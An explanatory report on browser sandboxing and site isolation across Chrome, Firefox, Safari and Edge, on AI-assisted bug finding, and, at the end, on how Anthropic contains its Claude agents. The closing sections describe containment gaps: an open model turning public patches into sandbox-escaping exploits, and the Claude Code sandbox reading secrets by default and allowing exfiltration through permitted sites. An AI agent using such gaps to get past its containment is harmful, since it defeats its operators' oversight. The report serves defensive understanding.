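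Memory overhead looked much higher in tests of single pages. Reis and colleagues loaded each of 11 popular pages with no other tabs open. Memory use rose by 89% for wowprogress.com, which needed ten processes. Amazon and SeatGuru each needed five, but memory use rose by only 5% for Amazon and 31% for SeatGuru, because Amazon's page already used much more memory. Frames in these tests also had no other tabs to share processes with, whereas real users had a median of four tabs open.

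The field experiment is the better guide to how much more memory desktop users needed, since it measured their own browsing and had a proper control group. Google was testing its own product, but the result was not especially flattering. An increase of 9–13% is noticeable on a computer short of memory, and the people who used the least memory had the largest percentage increase. Still, the increase was far smaller than in 2008, when moving to several processes nearly tripled the memory needed for a popular page. The engineering work was a greater burden than the extra memory.

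### Did it make Chrome safer?

Reis and colleagues found 94 security bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let an attacker get past the same-origin policy and read pages from other sites. Site Isolation protects against bugs of this kind, except where the attacker and the victim belong to the same site or the data is of a type that Chrome doesn't isolate. Such bugs were common, at nearly 20 a year, but the count doesn't show what share of Chrome's security problems they made up or how many of them criminals had used.

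New reports of this kind also fell, from 9 in the six months before the launch to 2 in the six months after, and Site Isolation protected against those two as well. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall, because the 9 was probably not an unusual peak. The 94 reports over five years also average about 9 per half-year.

A better explanation is that researchers changed what they looked for. These bugs became much less useful on desktop computers as soon as Site Isolation arrived, so people had less reason to search for them. Site Isolation doesn't remove bugs from the rendering engine, so the engine could have contained just as many as before. The comparison has no control group to separate the two effects, and it counts reports rather than attacks.

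Researchers did find new targets. In the same period they reported 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites, which Site Isolation leaves unprotected. They also began attacking Site Isolation directly, and Google temporarily offered higher rewards for such bugs. Oskov and Reis showed some examples at a security conference in 2019. In one, a renderer process could name any origin when it requested stored data, and the browser process accepted it without checking. A compromised process could therefore read or delete the databases that other websites kept in the browser. Google paid $8,000 for another bug, which let an attacker load their own page in the victim site's process and run code there.

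Spectre attacks also remained possible. In *Spook.js*, Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues used speculative execution to attack Chrome even with Site Isolation on. The attack takes considerable expertise, according to The Hacker News (2021), and Chrome responded by stopping extensions from sharing processes with one another. Bypasses were still turning up in November 2026, when Debian listed one in Chrome's filter on cross-site data. Google had rated it low in severity and fixed it in Chrome 157.

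### The smaller version on Android

Phones have less memory than desktop computers. They also usually have one active tab, and Android shuts down background processes, so a new frame can seldom share an existing process. Chromium's *Re-Think* document put the extra memory for full isolation at more than 10% on many Android devices and called that overhead potentially prohibitive.

When Chrome 77 brought Site Isolation to Android in 2019, it therefore covered only sites where people enter passwords, and only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory. Once a user had entered a password on a site, Chrome gave that site its own process on future visits. Chrome also isolated sites on a starting list of those where many other people entered passwords. This version used 3–5% more memory.

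In 2021 Google extended isolation to sites where people sign in through another company, such as with a Google account, and to sites that send a particular security header. It said that isolating every site was still too resource-intensive for most Android devices. At the same time it turned off the compiler defences against Spectre on Android, because they slowed the browser and worked less well than isolation. Sites that were not isolated lost those defences without getting their own process, although their owners could now get one by sending the header.

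Partial isolation also needs a different check in the browser process. The jail checks are enough on a desktop computer, where every renderer process belongs to one site. On Android, some processes can load many sites, and the browser process must stop them from getting data that belongs to an isolated site. Chromium calls this a "citadel" check. Site Isolation can fail on Android too. ALT Linux's *Errata ALT-PU-2026-8548-2* (2026) lists a bug in Chrome for Android, which Chromium rated high severity, that let an attacker who controlled a renderer process bypass Site Isolation.

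By August 2026 the basic arrangement had not changed, and Android WebView, which other apps use to display web pages, still had no Site Isolation. Chrome makes an exception for people at unusual risk, such as journalists and elected officials. It isolates every site if they turn on Android's Advanced Protection and their phone has at least 4 GB of memory, according to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android*. Other Android users can turn on full isolation in Chrome's experimental settings, but it uses more memory.

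## Firefox, Safari and a withdrawn sandbox

Mozilla and Apple faced the same hostile web pages as Google, and Spectre affected their browsers too. Yet Mozilla finished isolating sites on desktop computers more than three years after Google, and Apple's engine still had site isolation off by default in June 2026. All three companies had known about Spectre since at least January 2018, so Mozilla and Apple weren't later because they were unaware of it.

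### Firefox's first split

In 2008 Firefox ran everything in one process. Mozilla started the Electrolysis project in 2009 to change that. It began with plug-ins such as Flash, which got their own process in 2010 so that a plug-in could crash without closing the browser. Separating web pages was much harder. Mozilla paused that work in late 2011 because it expected smaller changes to make Firefox more responsive sooner, and resumed it in 2013. The first ordinary users got a separate process for web pages with Firefox 48 in August 2016, almost eight years after Chrome's launch.

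Add-ons were a large part of the problem. An old Firefox add-on shared a process with any open page, so it could reach directly into the page and, for example, read the text that the user had selected. Once the page moved to another process, that code no longer worked. Mozilla wrote a compatibility layer to pass such requests between processes, but it was slow, and at first Mozilla did not turn on the new design for people with add-ons. In November 2017 it dropped support for the old kind of add-on, which angered some users and broke add-ons that nobody rewrote.

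Chrome had no extensions when it launched, so Google never had to make this choice. That supports the view that having no existing users helped Google in 2008.

### Eight shared processes

Firefox gradually raised the number of processes for web pages, which Mozilla calls content processes, from one to four and then to eight. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) describes the design as of that April. A parent process, the equivalent of Chrome's browser process, launched eight low-privilege content processes, up to two more with some extra privileges, and four for jobs such as networking and media decoding.

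This gave the user's files some protection from a hostile page, much as Chrome's 2008 sandbox did, but it did little to protect one site from another. In Gakhokidze's example, a user has a bank and an attacker's site open in separate tabs, and Firefox happens to put both in the same process. The attacker can then use a Spectre-like attack to read the bank password from that process's memory.

Firefox generally loaded an embedded frame in the same process as the page around it, so a hostile page could embed the target site and be fairly sure of sharing its memory. Some sites refuse to appear in frames, which prevents this attack, but many pages are meant for embedding. A hostile page in a separate tab would have had a one-in-eight chance of sharing the bank's process if Firefox had assigned tabs at random.

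Like Google, Mozilla had first responded to Spectre by making it harder for pages to measure time precisely. Gakhokidze calls the industry's early countermeasures "band-aid" fixes that slowed software down and were meant to be temporary.

### Project Fission

Mozilla began its site isolation project, Fission, in about April 2018 and announced it in February 2019. By May 2021 it was testing Fission with some users of its preview versions, and in December 2021 it brought Fission to all desktop users with Firefox 95. Firefox 95 also introduced RLBox, a separate technique for confining individual software libraries.

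Fission puts the boundary between sites in nearly the same place as Chrome does. Firefox uses a community-maintained list of domains under which unrelated people can publish to tell sites apart. The list includes github.io, so a.github.io and b.github.io get separate processes even though they look like parts of one domain.

Firefox 95 came three years and seven months after Chrome 67 because Mozilla started its project, Fission, about five years after Google started its own. Fission took about three years and eight months, while Google's project took about five years.

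Mozilla also had an easier job in one respect, because by 2018 Google had already tried site isolation on the whole web, found many of the pages that broke, and told developers how to fix them. Firefox's engineers still had to change their own engine.

Mozilla most likely started Fission late because its first split, moving web pages out of Firefox's main process, was also late. Putting every site in its own process would have been hard while that move was under way, or while add-ons still relied on access to every page. Mozilla began Fission within months of dropping the old add-ons. But Spectre became public in between, and Gakhokidze presents the project as a response to it, so the timing doesn't show whether Spectre or the end of the old add-ons mattered more.

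Memory was another obstacle. Every process uses some memory before it loads anything, and this overhead matters much more with dozens of processes than with eight. Mozilla's engineers spent much of 2018 reducing it. Mozilla also cut about 250 jobs in August 2020, in the middle of the project, though it's hard to say whether this delayed Fission.

Gakhokidze also lists some benefits that users might notice. Heavy computation on one page should no longer slow pages in other processes, and a crash should take down fewer tabs. She presents these benefits as extras and gives no measurements. They were probably larger for Firefox than for Chrome, which had rarely packed so many tabs into so few processes.

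### Safari's early start

Apple made the first split much sooner than Mozilla. In April 2010 its engineers Anders Carlsson and Sam Weinig announced WebKit2, a version of Safari's engine that ran web content in a separate process. As MacRumors' *Apple's WebKit2 Coming Soon, Will Offer 'Sandboxing' of Processes* explains, Apple built the split into WebKit so that other applications using the engine could have it too, whereas Google had built its split into Chrome, on top of WebKit. When Apple announced WebKit2, the code could barely run a demonstration browser. Apple shipped it in Safari 5.1 in July 2011, less than three years after Chrome's launch.

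Safari's engine was also old code, so the age of the code alone can't explain why Mozilla took five years longer. But Safari had only gained its official extension system in 2010, and far fewer people depended on extensions that a split could break.

In 2013 Google left the WebKit project and created its own engine, Blink, partly because supporting both ways of splitting WebKit into processes made the shared code too complicated. Google did most of its work on Site Isolation after that, in code it no longer shared with Apple.

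After Spectre, Apple took an intermediate step. In *Changeset 238137 in webkit*, dated 13 November 2018, Niwa (2018) made Safari's engine on the Mac switch to a new process when a tab moved from one site to another. The change evidently ran into trouble, because a day later Dumez (2018), in *Enable process swap on cross-site navigation by default on macOS*, wrote of landing it "again" after some other fixes. Process swapping keeps a hostile page from sharing a process with the next site the user visits in that tab, but it doesn't separate the page from the frames inside it.

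### What iLeakage could read

Pop-up windows were another gap. In October 2023 Jason Kim, Stephan van Schaik, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom published *iLeakage*, a speculative execution attack on Safari. A hostile page opened the target site in a new window, and Safari ran both in the same process, so the hostile page could read the target's data from that process's memory.

Apple had made Safari's clocks less precise and limited which memory addresses a script could reach, but the researchers got around both defences. They raced two operations against each other instead of using a clock, and which one finished first showed whether the data was in the cache. They recovered the subject lines of messages in a Gmail inbox, an Instagram password autofilled by a password manager, and a YouTube viewing history from Chrome on an iPhone. Chrome was vulnerable there because Apple required it to use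 WebKit.

The attack was difficult to build and took about five minutes to calibrate on a new device. The researchers knew of no criminals using it. The attack is therefore good evidence that Safari users' accounts were exposed more than five years after Spectre became public, but not that the delay led to thefts.

The researchers reported the attack to Apple in September 2022, 13 months before they published it. At publication, Apple's defence was available only on Macs, where it was off by default and marked as unstable. The defence put a pop-up from another site in a new process. Full site isolation would also do this for frames from other sites.

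### Moving WebKit's frames apart

In about March 2023, an engineer on the WebKit developer mailing list described site isolation as in its "early stages" with "a long way to go". Apple had been thinking about it since before then. Wilander (2025) opened a public entry for the project, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, in February 2025 and noted that Apple had tracked it internally for quite some time.

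According to WebKit's guide to site isolation, its engineers planned to put each site's frames in a separate process, fix everything this broke, and then fix whatever the repairs slowed down. In January 2025 they were still on the second step.

Most of the remaining bugs had the same cause, which the guide sums up as "we used to follow a pointer to another frame and now we can't." A pointer is the address of something in a process's own memory, so it is useless if the frame is in another process. The engineers usually fix this in one of three ways:

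- They send the other frame a message instead of calling its code directly.
- They copy the necessary information to every process in advance. This is only safe for information that isn't sensitive, because a speculative execution attack could read the copies.
- They move the job to a trusted process that holds no web content.

Occasionally the right fix is to do nothing, because the old code would have refused access to a frame from another site anyway.

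A script may refer to the second frame in the window that opened its parent's window, so every process needs a map of all the frames' positions, including frames it can't read. The processes must also keep details such as frame names in sync. If each one waited for the others to confirm every change, the browser would soon stop responding, so WebKit sends updates without waiting, and a trusted process keeps the authoritative version.

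To find what is broken, the engineers reuse WebKit's collection of about 90,000 tests. They run a test inside a frame from another site, first with isolation off and then with it on, and compare the results. A difference usually means a feature doesn't work yet.

Google's engineers had to do much the same work, and it explains why such a project takes years, but not why Apple was at an early stage in 2023, nearly five years after Chrome had shown that the design worked.

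### Has Safari shipped it?

The project was still active in 2026. In February, *An iframe WebContent process can potentially be shortly suspended on launch* (Vollan, 2026) reported a bug that could briefly pause an embedded frame's new process, and a fix landed the next day. Safari keeps recently visited pages in memory so that the back button can show them at once, but with site isolation on, it kept them only if a developer had also turned on a second setting. In June, *Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active* (Suzuki, 2026) made that setting turn on automatically with site isolation.

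Site isolation itself was still off by default that month. *Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`* (Jenner, 2026) described a new test option that would "simulate the case where we enable SI by default". Engineers would hardly need that option if site isolation were already on by default. The option has separate sets of expected results for Macs and iPhones, so Apple is evidently preparing site isolation for both.

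Safari 27.0 followed in September 2026. The table of contents in WebKit's announcement (2026) doesn't list site isolation, but that is weak evidence, because the release also contained 844 fixes and Apple could have turned the feature on quietly. Safari probably still lacked full site isolation on Macs and iPhones that autumn.

Apple may also end up with partial site isolation on some devices. In October 2025, *Add preference for always isolating some sites when shared process site isolation is enabled* (Nham, 2025) added a setting for a mode in which some sites share a process and others always get their own. This resembles Chrome's arrangement on Android, and the reason may also be memory, though Nham doesn't state one in the entry.

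WebKit browsers outside Apple's platforms are further behind. Alex Christensen of Apple wrote to the mailing list in July 2025 that he had seen no progress there in about two years, and asked whether anyone planned to do the work.

### Microsoft's virtual machine for untrusted sites

Mozilla and Apple were slow, but Microsoft was the only one of the three to give up on a boundary it had shipped. In October 2017 it released Application Guard, a feature of Windows 10 for businesses. An administrator listed the sites the company trusted, and the Edge browser opened any other site in a small virtual machine with its own Windows kernel. An attacker who took over both the browser and that kernel would still have had to break through the hypervisor to reach the employee's files.

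This was a stronger boundary than Chrome's sandbox, which a flaw in Windows could defeat. It was also much more noticeable. The computer needed a processor with at least four cores and support for virtual machines, and Microsoft recommended 8 GB of memory. By default, cookies and downloads did not carry over between sessions. Administrators had to maintain the list of trusted sites and decide whether employees could print or copy text from other sites.

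Microsoft announced in December 2023 that it was retiring Application Guard for Edge, and it left the feature out of the version of Windows 11 released in 2024. In the notice, Microsoft referred customers to Edge's other security features but didn't say how many people had used Application Guard or why it was ending. One plausible reason is that the virtual machine was still inconvenient but added less protection than it had in 2017, because Edge had used Google's engine, with its sandbox and Site Isolation, since 2020.

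Application Guard also shows a problem with predicting from the browser record. Chrome's sandbox and Site Isolation are famous partly because they lasted. Anyone who studies only sandboxes that survived will conclude that vendors keep their sandboxes, whatever the true rate of failure. It is also hard to tell from the survivors alone why they lasted. Even if all of them were nearly invisible to users, that would mean little until we knew whether the failures were too. Application Guard was noticeable to users, which fits the idea that invisible boundaries last longer, but it is only one case.

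### Which explanations fit the dates

| Vendor | Boundary | Date | Delay behind Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Separate process for web pages | July 2011 | 2 years 10 months |
| Mozilla | Separate process for web pages | August 2016 (first users) | 7 years 11 months |
| Mozilla | Site isolation on desktop | December 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| Apple | Site isolation | Off by default in June 2026 | More than 8 years |
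| Microsoft | Virtual machine for untrusted sites | October 2017, retirement announced December 2023 | Chrome had no equivalent |

The dates of the first split fit the add-on explanation well. Google had no add-ons to break, Apple had few and Mozilla had many, and they finished in that order. Add-ons explain much less about site isolation, where Apple fell behind Mozilla.

Apple's delay looks more like a matter of priorities than of money, since Apple is far richer than Mozilla and could have hired more engineers for the project. Weak competition may have contributed, because no other browser on the iPhone could offer site isolation while Apple required them all to use WebKit. But Safari was just as late on the Mac, where people could switch to Chrome or Firefox. Either too few people switched for this reason to worry Apple, or Apple set its priorities for WebKit, which Safari uses on both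 devices, with the iPhone in mind.

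## Browser sandbox escapes and the response

Even a sandbox with holes in it makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to find a hole as well as a way to take over the page's process.

### Why one flaw is rarely enough

An attacker who wants to install spyware through a web page usually needs two flaws, one to take over the renderer process and another to escape its sandbox. The second can be in the operating system or in one of the browser's more privileged processes. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* that attackers routinely combine flaws this way.

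Both flaws have to work on the victim's version of the browser and operating system at the same time, so a fix for either one breaks the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each flaw has a 50% chance of staying unfixed for six months. If they are fixed independently, the chance that both last that long is 25%. The attacker also has to find or buy two flaws instead of one.

At the Pwn2Own hacking competition in 2025, researchers twice took over a Firefox content process. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) reports that neither attack got out of the sandbox, so neither could have taken control of the user's computer. Mozilla still fixed both flaws. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025) reports that the update came 11 hours after the second demonstration, compared with 21 hours the year before.

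A case from Samsung phones shows what can happen without a sandbox. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks in 2025, describes malicious pictures that people had apparently received over WhatsApp. A Samsung service automatically scanned new pictures and decoded them with its full privileges, so one flaw in the decoder was enough to give the attacker access to every photo and video on the phone. Chrome has decoded pictures inside its sandbox since 2008, so a similar flaw there would have given the attacker much less access.

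### Known attacks

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 of them across all kinds of software in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total (at most eight), a historic low. The researchers think this suggests browser hardening is working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding.

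The low may not have lasted. By 10 November 2026, attackers had exploited eight zero-days that year in Chrome alone, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026). The comparison is rough because the two tallies may follow different rules. Both also count browser flaws of every kind, many of which don't break the sandbox. The Next Web (2026) reported that the sixth Chrome zero-day, a flaw in the V8 JavaScript engine, let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox.

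In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky discovered attackers using a sandbox escape in Chrome on Windows against Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies. Windows programs refer to open files and other resources by numbers called handles, and Chrome's code for passing messages between processes failed to check for certain special handles. A hijacked renderer process could exploit this to run code in more privileged processes. Google released a fix within a week of Kaspersky's report. Mozilla's developers then checked Firefox for the same mistake, found a similar one and fixed it two days after Google.

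Attackers also got out of Chrome on Android through the software that controls the phone's graphics chip. Charrier and colleagues describe two such attacks, one on Qualcomm's Adreno chips and one on Mali chips. Each combined a flaw in Chrome's renderer, one in the graphics software and one lower down in the system. In response to the Mali attack, Google changed ANGLE, the part of Chrome that translates a page's graphics commands, to block the sequence of commands that triggered the flaw. Charrier and colleagues don't identify the targets or say how quickly the fixes arrived. For the first time, they attribute more of the year's zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups.

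According to Charrier and colleagues, every 2025 browser escape they examined depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware, whereas some escapes from 2021 and 2023 were generic to the browser sandbox. This fits the idea that the sandbox itself has become harder to break. But Google's classification slightly favors Google, because the Windows escape relied on how Windows object handles behave and also on a missing check in Chrome.

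These counts include only detected attacks, and they exclude attacks on flaws the vendor has already fixed, which can still work on anyone who hasn't installed the update. A flaw used against ten people counts the same as one used against ten thousand. An attack that needs three flaws can add three to the total, so better defences can raise the count by forcing attackers to combine more flaws.

### Smaller sandboxes and safer code

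One response to escapes was to confine smaller pieces of the browser. Firefox already ran audio and video decoders in a separate process, but Holley explains that doing the same for many other components would take too much memory and rewriting. For example, he thought nobody would seriously consider giving the XML parser its own process.

RLBox, which Mozilla developed with university researchers, confines a library without moving it to another process. The build system translates the library into WebAssembly, a format designed for running untrusted code on web pages. It then translates the result back into C and compiles it with the rest of Firefox. These translations prevent the library from jumping to unexpected parts of the program or accessing memory outside a region set aside for it.

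The rest of Firefox still has to use the library's results, which an attacker may have altered, so RLBox marks every value from the library as tainted and the programmer has to check it before use. The first five sandboxed components were the font library Graphite, the spellchecker Hunspell and the media library Ogg in Firefox 95, and the XML parser Expat and the font library Woff2 in Firefox 96. Some components aren't suitable because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or because any slowdown would be unacceptable.

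Google built a comparable layer around V8. The V8 sandbox puts the objects that scripts work with in a large reserved region of memory, and V8 reaches things outside that region through tables instead of raw memory addresses. An attacker who corrupts an object should be unable to change the rest of the renderer process. To reach the user's files, the attacker would have to escape this region and then the renderer's own sandbox.

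Mozilla also planned to give Firefox a separate, sandboxed graphics process on every operating system in 2026. As part of the change, it stopped rating flaws in the graphics code as full sandbox escapes. That is reasonable, because an attacker would now need another flaw to escape, but a fall in Firefox's count of escapes could partly reflect the new definition.

Both companies' sandboxes exist largely because browsers contain so much C++, a language in which small memory mistakes can let an attacker take over a program. One common mistake, called use-after-free, is to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. The Chrome flaw that attackers were exploiting in November 2026 was a use-after-free. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes several protections, including MiraclePtr, which is meant to make these mistakes harmless. Google's engineers have also been changing code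 so that a list's length is stored with its address and the program can check that it stays within the list. About 97% of Chrome's own code now passes strict compiler checks for this.

Google expects runtime protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years, so it is writing more new components in Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory mistakes before the program runs. Chrome's engineers follow a "Rule of Two", under which C++ code that handles untrusted data has to run in a sandbox. Rust code can handle the same data inside the privileged browser process, which Google welcomes because sandboxing slows the browser down. In those places safer code would replace the sandbox instead of adding to it, so no sandbox would limit the damage if the Rust code contained a mistake unrelated to memory.

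### Hundreds of bugs at once

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and the main reason for the increase was AI. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla statement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 security bugs fixed in Firefox 148, and that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview found another 271 fixed in Firefox 150. Nobody had reported attackers using these bugs, so they weren't zero-days in the sense used above, despite the title.

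Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla rates bugs mostly by how the browser crashes, and it assumes that someone could exploit any serious memory error with enough effort. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the computer, or even that anyone had built a working attack.

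Mozilla hasn't published how many of the 271 were sandbox escapes. It released details of 12 bugs from the wider effort. By their descriptions, four could help an attacker move from a content process into the privileged parent process, though one of those would need a further flaw in an image decoder. A fifth allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the code that checks values coming from a confined library. Mozilla called its selection somewhat arbitrary, so these 12 can't be used to estimate the proportion among the rest. They do show that AI can find the second flaw of a pair, the sandbox escape, as well as the first. Mozilla's older automated testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs, had rarely found sandbox escapes.

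Outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript builds its objects, in the parent process. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes instead of fixing each bug separately. When its engineers read the models' logs in 2026, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, which the frozen prototypes had stopped.

Google saw a similar surge, fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July. The flaw in the headline was a sandbox escape that let a hijacked renderer process trick the browser process into reading files on the user's computer. The 2008 design was supposed to prevent this, and the flaw went unnoticed for more than 13 of the sandbox's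 18 years.

Google treats its bug-finding AI agents as potentially unsafe too. They run on locked-down machines without general internet access, and a separate system enforces egress control by checking each network request against a list of permitted destinations.

### Did fixes keep pace?

Measured by the number of fixes, the vendors did well. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Google received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and it began using AI to sort reports and draft fixes for most bugs. Chrome 151 had 370 security fixes (Google, 2026, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*) and Chrome 152 had 327 (Google, 2026). Chrome 153 had 230, including one for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*).

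Google was moving to more frequent major versions of Chrome at the time, and a shorter interval between versions means fewer fixes in each, so the falling numbers don't show that Chrome is running out of bugs.

How quickly Google fixes bugs is harder to judge. It says that sorting, fixing, testing and releasing take one to two days, but that can't be true of every serious bug. Chrome 152, released in August, fixed a critical flaw in ANGLE that someone had reported on 27 March. Chrome 151, released in July, fixed a critical flaw that Google had recorded on 18 May. These are only two examples, and complicated bugs may take longer to fix, but they suggest that some dangerous flaws went unfixed for months while the total number of fixes broke records.

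Firefox's published bug counts are hard to compare over time because Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one public entry and now publishes an entry for each. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of such entries are not a reliable measure of security, partly because vendors don't have to publish entries for bugs they find themselves.

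Mozilla was still finding many serious bugs in October. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) covered one release that month. The next release, Firefox 159, fixed 167 flaws. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported that 108 of these were high severity, including at least three that could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

### The gap between a fix and its installation

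A fix protects users only once it is running on their computers. Chrome has downloaded updates silently since 2008, but it normally applies them when the browser restarts, and many people leave their browsers open for weeks. Someone reported a Chrome zero-day on 6 November 2026, and Google shipped a fix three days later. The fix did nothing until the user restarted Chrome (Bailey, 2026, *CVE-2026-125350*). Google is working on a way to replace renderer processes one at a time while the browser stays open. Starting with version 150, Chrome on Macs restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

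Chrome and Firefox are open source, so a fix usually appears in the public code before it reaches users. The time between the two is called the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack browsers that don't have the fix yet. Attackers have known about the patch gap for decades, but exploiting it used to take considerable skill and speed.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an AI model from the company Z.ai that anyone can download, could turn browser fixes into attacks. It gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public by the day of the release, and told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached users. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the model built working attacks on all six versions tested, for about $1,000 each. Opening the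 resulting web page would have sent a file from the user's computer to the attacker.

The sandbox should prevent reading that file, so the model evidently found a way past it each time. The six versions were the current ones between 17 September and 26 October, so someone who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed. The test doesn't show that criminals did the same, but it weakens the argument that needing two flaws makes attacks difficult. If both fixes are public and neither has reached users, an attacker can learn about the flaws from the fixes instead of having to find them.

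Mozilla's response would make attacks somewhat harder again. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, describes a plan to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. For a period, attackers might be able to learn about a flaw in the code that displays pages but not about a way out of the sandbox. They would have to find that second flaw themselves, in code that Mozilla had already searched with AI. Mozilla hasn't said when it will start, and it doesn't want the plan to delay fixes.

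It has already moved to weekly updates and gone back to keeping certain tests private until the fix ships, because a test for a bug can reveal how the bug works. Google introduced weekly security updates too, and by July was trying two a week. Neither company can eliminate the delay, because a rushed fix might break the browser for everyone. Companies that build browsers on Google's code, such as Microsoft and Opera, have to ship their own updates after Google publishes a fix.

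### Attackers or defenders?

Holley's case for the defenders is that Firefox contains a finite number of defects and that Mozilla can now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also got early access to stronger models than most attackers had. Since February it had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, and each removed a flaw that an attacker with a similar model might have found later.

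The bugs may be finite, but in autumn 2026 there was no sign that they were nearly gone. In November OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Engineers also keep adding code, which can contain new bugs, although both companies were using or planning to use AI to check changes before release. Vendors have to find nearly all the flaws because an attacker needs only one usable pair.

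In the long run, AI bug finding probably favours browser vendors, because they can search their code before release and a fix eventually protects almost everyone. In 2026 it also helped attackers by making it easy to turn a public fix into an attack. For now, the advantage depends more on how quickly vendors can get fixes onto people's computers than on who finds more bugs.

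## Containment in Anthropic's Claude products

Anthropic released three commercial AI agents in the two years to May 2026 and contained each one differently. Claude.ai, best known as a chat website, can also write and run code. Claude Code works on software projects on a developer's own computer. Claude Cowork does general office work on a desktop computer.

Anthropic described the three designs, and several of their failures, in its May 2026 post on containment. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandboxing products are poorly documented, called it a "fantastic overview". The post is a company's account of its own products, and outside researchers have since published problems that it doesn't cover. Anthropic's website says the post was last changed on 18 October 2026, but that was probably an automatic re-save, because the site dates a change to another post, Anthropic's *How we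 built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), four seconds later.

### A temporary container for claude.ai

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a set of processes and files that the server keeps apart from everything else it runs. Anthropic uses gVisor, existing software that handles a program's requests to the operating system so that most of them never reach the server's kernel. The container's files last only for the session.

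The code runs in a container and can't touch the user's computer, so a bad command can't delete anything there. Users don't have to approve or understand commands either. Starting the container takes a little time, and Claude has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on the files on someone's laptop. These limits are acceptable for people who mostly want answers and the occasional generated file.

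Anthropic's main concerns with this design were protecting its own servers and keeping customers from accessing one another's data. Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring networks and requiring internal services to authenticate to each other. Of the three designs, this one is the most like a browser's. The code needs very little from outside the boundary, so a strict boundary blocks little that users want.

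### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most Claude Code users were developers, who could read a command and judge whether it was safe.

Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them carefully. In its usage data, users approved about 93% of requests.

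The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a developer who read every one might have approved just as many. To measure carelessness, we would need to know how many harmful requests people approved. Anthropic also found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Some had evidently switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic doubts that this is reliable either, because users have to notice when the agent goes off track, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands.

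Even if all users were paying attention, they had to approve about 13 requests for each one they refused, which is a lot of interruption for a tool that is supposed to work on its own.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced features based on sandboxing. The sandbox uses existing tools, Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Because the operating system limits what a command can do while it runs, Claude Code doesn't have to ask permission before running each command. Permission requests fell by 84%.

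The 84% figure apparently comes from use inside Anthropic, and customers with different tools may see a smaller reduction. It also counts interruptions, not accidents or attacks. Still, reducing interruptions gives Anthropic a reason to build a sandbox even for customers who don't worry about security. Chrome's separate processes also had a benefit besides security in 2008.

### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

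The sandbox applies to shell commands, which developers would otherwise type into a terminal, and to any processes those commands start. According to Anthropic's documentation, several other parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Tools the user connects on the same computer run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands set to run automatically at certain points.

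A sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, plus any others the user adds. By default it can read almost everything on the computer, including files with passwords and access keys, unless the user lists the ones to protect. Internet Explorer 7's Protected Mode had the same weakness.

Claude Code makes up for some of this by controlling the network. The list of permitted destinations starts empty, and every connection has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination's name. A command that tries to contact a new destination has to wait for a decision. The proxy doesn't normally look inside encrypted traffic, so permitting a large site such as github.com can give an attacker somewhere to send stolen files.

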